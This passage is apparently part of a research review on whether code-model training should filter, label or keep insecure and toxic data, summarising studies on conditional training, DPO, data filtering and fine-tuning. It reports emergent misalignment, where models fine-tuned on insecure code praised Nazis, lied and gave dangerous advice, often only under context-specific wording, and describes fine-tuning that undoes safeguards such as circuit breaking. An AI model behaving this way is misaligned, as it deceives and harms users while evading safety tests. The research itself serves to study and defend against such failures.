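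*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives two more reasons to keep bad data: good training data is scarce, and a less varied collection can make a model less robust. Filtering also throws away good material next to the bad. *FLUX* (2026) reports that, in tests on web text, a filter that rejected whole pages matched two public collections on benchmarks but did not beat them. A filter that removed noisy lines did beat them, though by less than half a point.

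The argument for removing bad code is that a model that never learns to write it doesn't have to be steered away from it later. A model trained on labelled bad code can still write it, so the label has to prevent this on every prompt, including prompts full of insecure code. Preference training has a similar weakness if it suppresses the model's tendency to write bad code without removing it.

### How a label changes the output

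Conditional training uses the same next-token exercise as ordinary pre-training. A judge first gives each line *x*ᵢ of a file a score *R*(*x*ᵢ). The developer then puts a marker *c*ᵢ in front of the line, which means "good" if the score reaches a threshold *t* and "bad" otherwise. For a file of *n* lines, training maximises

ln π(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. Filtering uses no markers. It maximises

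ln π(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) if (*R*(*x*₁) + … + *R*(*x*ₙ)) / *n* > *t*

and ignores every file whose average score is too low. When a conditionally trained model is in use, the prompt begins with the good marker.

If the model has learned the labelled data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives its probability of writing an output *y* after that marker:

P(*y* | good) = P(*y*) × P(good | *y*) / P(good)

In the earlier example, the judge accepts 90% of good code and 5% of bad code, so the good marker would raise the share of safe lookups from 2% to 27%. Filtering the same lookups with the same judge would also leave 27% safe. Preference training has the same optimum if the reward for each output is β ln P(good | *y*), because exp(reward / β) is then P(good | *y*).

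Labelling can't make up for poor judgements about which code is bad, and in theory it leads to the same output as filtering. But with labels, the model also trains on the code a filter would remove, and the developer does not have to repeat the remaining code to fill a long training run.

Labels on single lines could be especially useful for security. In a file of 200 lines, one injection flaw hardly changes the average score, so a filter based on that average would probably keep the file, whereas a line label would mark the flaw. The labelled data would also include files in which a safe lookup follows an unsafe one, which might teach a model to write safe code next to unsafe code.

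### Filtering against labelling

Korbak and colleagues compared the two methods directly on three separate tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal data, and writing Python that follows PEP 8. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each.

The first two tasks used training data of 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection. One program estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic, and another counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The third task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub, and a style checker counted the violations on each line.

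They also tested three other methods. One lowers the probability of the tokens in bad passages, and two give more weight to passages with higher scores. Each trained model generated 4,096 samples without a prompt, and the same program that had scored the training data scored the samples.

To estimate how much ability a model lost under each method, the researchers measured its KL divergence from a much more capable model, which was GPT-3 for text and a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex for code.

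Conditional training did best on toxicity by both measures. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, 92% lower than the 0.0141 from ordinary pre-training. On personal data, no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering was also effective, but on personal data and code it left the model further from the capable model than any other method did.

On code, filtering produced the fewest style violations, followed by conditional training. Filtering also did better on HumanEval, where models trained with feedback generally solved fewer problems than the ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues found that only filtering closed this gap when models had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better on HumanEval than filtering or the two weighting methods.

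Filtering thus seemed to reduce ability the most when measured by KL divergence, but the least when measured by HumanEval. The results can differ because Codex learned from public code and presumably breaks PEP 8 fairly often, so a model that rarely breaks it will diverge from Codex even if it programs equally well. HumanEval is better evidence about ability because it tests whether programs work, and by that measure filtering was the better choice for code.

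It is less clear why style labels would make programs less correct. A model this small may have little capacity for learning about untidy code. The result also concerns only style, which is a shallow kind of quality. The unsafe `find_user` conforms to PEP 8, so both methods would treat it as good code.

The comparison was also uneven, because filtering was applied to whole files and labels to single lines. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on short passages than on whole documents. Some of the labels' advantage on text may therefore come from evaluating smaller pieces, which could also be done with a filter.

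The researchers then used another language model to write prompts that would draw out bad output. Over ten rounds, it built on the prompts that had worked best. Models trained with conditional training or filtering generally resisted these prompts better than models trained with the other methods. None of the models was secure, though, and their scores were still getting worse in the tenth round.

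### Feedback from the start or at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback could wait until after pre-training. They trained one model normally on half of the data, then with labels on the remaining 1.66 billion tokens. They trained another with labels on only the last tenth, about 300 million tokens.

Models trained with labels from the start scored better on all three tasks than models given labels later. The model with labels throughout wrote 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when labels began halfway through training and 2.3 when they began near the end. The researchers describe a significant gap for toxicity and personal data but not for PEP 8, the Python style guide, so the evidence for labeling early is weakest on code.

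The models that received feedback late also received less of it, so the experiment does not separate timing from amount. Even the shorter run used 10% of the training budget, far more than fine-tuning usually uses, so the advantage of early labels is more impressive.

However, the reported comparison used only supervised training for the late feedback. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive, and they did not test DPO. Their results therefore show that early labels beat late labels in very small models, but not how early labels compare with DPO or modern reinforcement learning.

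### Preference training on a model that has seen bad data

Keeping bad data could also make later preference training more effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%.

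Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxic text. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from a model's internal state. These were more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the one with none. They suggest that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, and that more examples would reduce this overlap and make toxicity easier to suppress.

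They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

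Steering shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes. The strong version made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean text before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO lowered its toxicity by 22 points, compared with only 2.5 points for the model trained on clean text. On a second set of prompts, the toxicity scores after DPO were 13.0 with 4chan data and 29.7 without it. On the first set, DPO worked slightly less well with 20% 4chan data than with 10%, so the benefit had a limit.

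Li and colleagues also tested two ways of labelling toxicity in the training text. On the first set of prompts, models trained on the labelled text scored 22.0 and 19.0, better than a model trained with 10% unlabelled 4chan data and then DPO. On the second set they scored 28.3 and 30.1, much worse than the DPO model's 13.0. Labelling bad data was not clearly better or worse than leaving it unlabelled and using preference training afterwards.

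These results support Rafailov and colleagues' approach, but they may not carry over to code. C4 contains very little toxic text, while code cleaned with a static analyser still contains many flaws that the analyser's rules don't cover. Ordinary code filters may never remove enough bad examples to cause the problem Li and colleagues describe.

Toxic posts also tend to use different words from ordinary posts, while the two versions of `find_user` differ by only a few characters. Insecurity covers many unrelated mistakes, so a model may not represent it as a single property that training can reduce.

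### Can a model be too sheltered?

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing harmful text could make a model less safe. They rated web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and again on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

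| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The second row supports keeping bad examples, since the model trained on everything complied 5 points less often than the one trained only on harmless text, which the researchers think had not learned how to respond to harmful material. The later rows support a different approach, in which rewritten texts kept the information but explained the danger, and refusals demonstrated the behaviour that the test measured. For code, the equivalent might be an article that shows the unsafe `find_user`, explains the attack and gives the fix.

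The best model also used labels. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, so that tags made up 5% of the text. During generation, a search procedure compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag. The procedure thus used the model's own knowledge of harmful text to judge the continuations. A similar search during code generation could reject a half-written query if the model predicted a security warning next.

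About 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags were used in pre-training, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. The timing of the tags may not explain the whole difference, because the first model's data also seems to have included the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, while Maini and colleagues describe the second model's pre-training as standard.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers, compared models that received the rewritten texts, refusals and tags from the start, or after 20% or 60% of 600 billion training tokens. Before that point, the models were trained on safe text alone. A fourth model was trained only on safe text for the full run, and it was again the least safe base model.

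With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training. With the search that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was best. Korbak and colleagues' finding in favour of feedback from the start therefore depends on how the model will use that feedback. Sam and colleagues' result does not directly contradict that finding, because their models saw only safe text before the interventions began, while Korbak and colleagues' models first learned from unlabelled text of all kinds.

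Both safety studies measure how often a model completes or complies with something harmful. A programmer who requests `find_user` is making a harmless request, and the model fails by answering it badly. Korbak and colleagues' tests without prompts are closer to that situation, and filtering worked well in those tests.

### Quality labels for code

Labelling is still unusual in research on code. In their review, He and colleagues divide the remedies for flawed training data into removal, transformation, selection and expansion, with no category for labels. An early example of labelling is *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), which describes fine-tuning models to make programs faster. The researchers marked the best tenth of the optimised solutions to each task "10/10", the next tenth "9/10" and so on, so that a user could later ask for the fastest code.

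Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tested quality labels in pre-training on a much larger scale than Korbak and colleagues did. A language model rated each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The researchers then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", at the start of each document.

The researchers trained models with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens, with and without labels on a selection of mathematics and code. Labels raised the HumanEval score from 32.8% to 37.7% and the MBPP score from 50.2% to 58.4%. The researchers also gave the model trained without labels prompts that included them, so the prompt wording alone does not explain the gains.

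Labels also helped with code that had already been improved. When Cui and colleagues continued training a model on SwallowCode, the collection of code that Fujii and colleagues had rewritten, labels added 9.2 points on HumanEval. In these continued-training experiments, models trained with labels did about as well as models trained without them when the prompt contained no label. Bayes' rule predicts this, since without a label the model should reproduce the whole mixture.

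The gains were smaller in fine-tuning, where the data was already more carefully selected. On one heavily filtered set of examples, labels lowered the average coding score by 0.9 points. Labels can help only if the documents differ in quality and the judge can tell them apart.

Labels improved HumanEval scores here but not in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, most likely because the labels measured different things. Theirs marked whether a line followed PEP 8, which has little to do with whether a program works. The labels here rated expertise and accuracy, which are probably more closely related to whether it works.

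Model size may matter too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that on web text, a large enough model trained for long enough can do better with unfiltered data than with filtered data. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of reaching that point for most of the filtered collections.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It argues that clean data helps because it is easier to learn from, and that a perfectly trained model would always predict dirty text best if it had learned from dirty text. Filtering would then be most useful for small models and short training runs. But a model that predicts dirty code well also predicts its bugs, so a large model would still need a label or preference training to avoid writing them.

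Cui and colleagues' main experiments compare labelled data with the same data unlabelled, so they do not show whether filtering would have done as well. For code, the experiments measured correctness on short problems, and none of the five ratings concerned security.

A written comment could be more specific. For example, it could identify a query as open to injection, if the judge had noticed the flaw. Cui and colleagues also trained models with one or two sentences of criticism before each document, which improved scores by an average of 2.6 points over other forms of feedback.

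### Finding and repairing bugs

None of these experiments tests the main argument for keeping bad code, that a model needs it to find and repair bugs. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write new functions, and Improta and colleagues also tested only newly written code.

The closest evidence comes from studies of toxic text. Li and colleagues found that their models recognised toxicity better after training on more toxic text. They also cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it. The same could be true of vulnerable code, but a model trained without vulnerable programs can still learn about vulnerabilities from textbooks, security advisories and discussions between programmers.

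Researchers could test this directly by pre-training models on three versions of the same dataset, with the vulnerable files removed, labelled or left unchanged. They would then ask each model to write new code, find flaws in existing code and repair them. If removal made the new code safer but the repairs worse, developers would have to choose between safer code and better repairs, or use labels to avoid the choice.

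Bug-fix commits, like those in *Seed-Coder*'s training data, might be another option, because each one already labels the old version of the code as bad. A developer could remove buggy files from the rest of the data and still teach the model about bugs from these commits, so the model would rarely see a bug presented as ordinary code.

### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing examples of a skill does not always remove the skill, because a model can acquire it in other ways. The Chinese company Moonshot AI measured this in October 2026 while preparing to publish its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download and modify a published model, so the company wanted to make Kimi less useful to hackers. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding skills.

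*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws. A version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's ability to write attacks to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both, but most of the ability survived. This is probably because writing an attack also requires general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding out why a program crashes.

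The cuts also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it may have kept what K3 learned about attacks in pre-training. Filtering the data from the start might have had a larger effect.

Attack material is also different from insecure code. A model can write unsafe database queries without being able to exploit them, and one that can exploit them may be better at spotting them. Removing attack material could make a model less useful for security reviews. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint, and had to produce a working attack. Testing whether it could find and repair the same flaws would show whether its defensive ability had fallen as much as its offensive ability.

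## Do the bad patterns remain in the model after fine-tuning?

Moonshot made its cuts after pre-training, and Kimi kept most of its ability to write attacks. Preference training also comes late, and in theory it only changes the odds of outputs that the model could already produce. A model that has stopped building queries by joining strings may therefore still be able to do so.

### Erased or only unlikely?

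Suppose two models each write the unsafe `find_user` once in a thousand attempts. One learned from files that almost always bound parameters, and the other learned to join strings before it went through preference training. Each has about a 90% chance of writing no unsafe query in a test of 100 lookups, so the test would most likely reveal no problem in either. But if some unusual prompt multiplied the second model's odds of joining strings by 1,000, its rate of unsafe queries would rise from 0.1% to about 50%.

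A practical definition of "erased" is that the pattern is no easier to bring back than in a model that never learned it. Requiring the pattern to be impossible would be too strict, because a language model gives every output some probability. Researchers can test for erasure by examining the model's internal state, by trying unusual contexts, or by training the model further and seeing how soon the pattern returns. Insecure code elsewhere in a project makes even recent agents write insecure code, which is one warning that bad patterns may remain.

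Rafailov and colleagues want the model to understand common mistakes, so it should retain some trace of the bad patterns. The trace becomes a problem when it can still determine what the model writes.

### What DPO changed inside a small model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for bad patterns that remained after fine-tuning in GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters). Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units. When the model's internal state matches a unit's pattern, the unit adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

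The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then searched for units whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. Many of these units promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one such vector while the model generated text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affected the output.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the model's parameters, including those of the toxic units, hardly changed. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic units less. When the researchers made seven of these units ten times as sensitive, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started. The model still predicted ordinary text as well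 as it had after DPO.

DPO had evidently not erased the toxic behaviour. But restoring it this way requires access to the model's parameters and knowledge of which units to change, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary user could restore it with a prompt.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, revised this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the toxic units to their activations after DPO and left the other units unchanged. If these units explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen as much as it did under DPO. It fell by only 24% of that amount in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

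The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across all the units. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. Because the changes are so small and widespread, Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by restoring the toxicity of GPT-2 medium, but that model is much smaller.

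Both papers suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small. If so, it preserves harmful abilities as well as useful ones during preference training.

Neither paper studied code, where the responsible units might be harder to find because few tokens appear only in insecure programs.

### Models that never learned the material

If fine-tuning only hides a pattern, a model that never learned the pattern should be harder to corrupt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge of dangerous biology. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents on the subject. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

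The comparison model was trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit breaking, which teaches a model to scramble its internal state when a forbidden subject comes up. Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and circuit breaking suppressed the dangerous knowledge about equally well.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas others had found that a few hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo safeguards added after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over such safeguards at more than tenfold.

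Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, because models could hardly have relearned it from text on unrelated subjects.

Filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions well when given the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, and combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone. But no defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the subject and put the answer in the prompt.

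### Is insecure code knowledge or a habit?

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose models became less safe when trained only on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

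Writing insecure code is mostly closer to a tendency than to specialised knowledge. To write the unsafe `find_user`, a model only needs to know how to write a query and join strings, and ordinary programming requires both. Even if a filter removed every unsafe query from the training data, the model could still combine these skills to write one. It could also copy an unsafe query from the project it was working on, much as the filtered biology models used the summaries in their prompts. Filtering might have a more lasting effect on flaws that do depend on specialised knowledge, such as a dangerous option of an obscure function.

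Unsafe code is also harder to separate from safe code, because a list of terms that caught the unsafe `find_user` would also catch the safe one and the useful code around it.

A company could bring back a coding assistant's bad patterns without meaning to, by fine-tuning the assistant on the company's own projects, which may contain years of queries built by joining strings. This could undo the developer's security work as easily as fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. To test whether filtering or preference training holds up better, researchers could take one model trained on filtered code and another corrected by preference training, choose versions that write unsafe queries equally often, and fine-tune both on the same old projects. If unsafe queries returned sooner in the second model, preference training had left more of the pattern in the model than filtering had.

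Korbak and colleagues found that feedback from the start of training works better than late feedback. This is consistent with bad patterns remaining after fine-tuning, but the advantage was least clear for code.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

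Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and on the original insecure answers with a reason added to the request. In one example, the user needed vulnerable code to teach a course on secure programming. Neither dataset caused the wider misbehaviour in their tests, although the second contained the same insecure code as the original.

How often the effect appears depends on the data and the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about security. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 19% to 27% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with insecure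 code, but found it weaker than with bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. When they mixed secure and insecure code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure to cause even mild misalignment.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learned in pre-training. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features. Fine-tuning had increased the activity of one feature that is normally active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and a malicious character is more likely to give answers with insecure code. Fine-tuning on such answers could therefore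 strengthen that character, along with the rest of its behaviour.

The earlier calculation about careful and careless authors shows why the user's reason could matter. Suppose that one author in a thousand is malicious and always writes vulnerable code, while the others do so 40% of the time. Each vulnerable answer multiplies the odds of malice by 2.5, so ten in a row raise the probability of malice to about 90%. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both kinds of author would write it, so the answers would not be evidence of malice. Public code would also be poor evidence of malice, because it mixes secure and insecure examples.

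Vetter and colleagues found further support for the explanation. When they strengthened a single feature in versions of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good answers, up to 62% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did, in up to 10% of answers.

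The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from the way language models write. Either way, the experiments with insecure code don't show that fine-tuning on the ordinary mixture of code on GitHub would make a coding assistant malicious, because they used answers written by a language model, and nearly all of those answers were bad.

### Undoing it with good examples

The misbehaviour can disappear quickly with further fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in all, though the paper says 120), 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on the same amount of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Such a small number of examples could hardly have taught the model to be helpful from scratch, so its original persona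 had probably remained available.

Retraining on good health advice mostly removed the malicious persona but did less to correct the insecure coding that had brought it out. By the end of the experiment, the model retrained on health advice wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Standard tests can also make the repair look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues asked models general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", first without changes and then with added wording that resembled the training data. The added wording told most models to put the answer in a Python string, but for the model trained on code for teaching, it mentioned preparing materials for a class. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

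| Model and fine-tuning data | Plain question | Wording like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

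Mixing good answers with the insecure code mostly taught the models to misbehave only in certain contexts. Even at 5% insecure code, some misalignment remained when the models were prompted for a Python string. Training on good answers after the insecure code worked far better but still left a little misalignment. Stating an educational purpose for the insecure code also did not fully remove misalignment in GPT-4.1, although the corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

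Coding assistants usually receive prompts that contain code, so a safety test that uses only plain conversation could miss the conditions in which they are most likely to misbehave. However, these figures measure harmful answers to general questions, not how often the repaired models still wrote insecure programs.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones.

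### Lasting damage from junk text

Poor data might also damage a model's good abilities in a way that later training can't easily repair. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this by continuing to train four models on Twitter posts. They defined junk as short, very popular posts, and compared it with an equal amount of text from long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions.

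The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the gap that remained between the damaged model and the original after the best repair attempt.

| Test | Original model | After long, ignored posts | After junk posts | Gap left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 17.3 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 9 |
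| Risk from harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 17.4 |

The researchers tried to repair the model with up to 50,000 instructions, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk data. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text, followed by instructions. Neither restored the original scores. Instructions helped more than web text, but reasoning barely recovered.

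Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deep-seated, but some of the remaining gap may not come from junk. The long, ignored posts did not count as junk, yet they made all three results worse, by 4 to 7 points. The attempted repair was also tiny compared with pre-training and used general material that did not target the damaged skills. A developer with more and better data might recover much more.

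The model's mistakes suggest that it had not simply lost its knowledge. In 84% of its failures on the science questions, it answered without reasoning first. When GPT-4o-mini criticised the model's answers over six rounds, the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original had and got more answers right. It did not improve when it criticised its own answers. GPT-4o-mini may have supplied some of the missing facts and logic, so the improvement does not prove that the original ability was intact.

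Xing and colleagues trained models on short, popular posts rather than code, and such posts are a poor substitute for badly written programs. If low-quality code did similar damage, a model trained on it would reason less well in addition to copying its flaws. The model would then write fewer good programs for preference training to reward.
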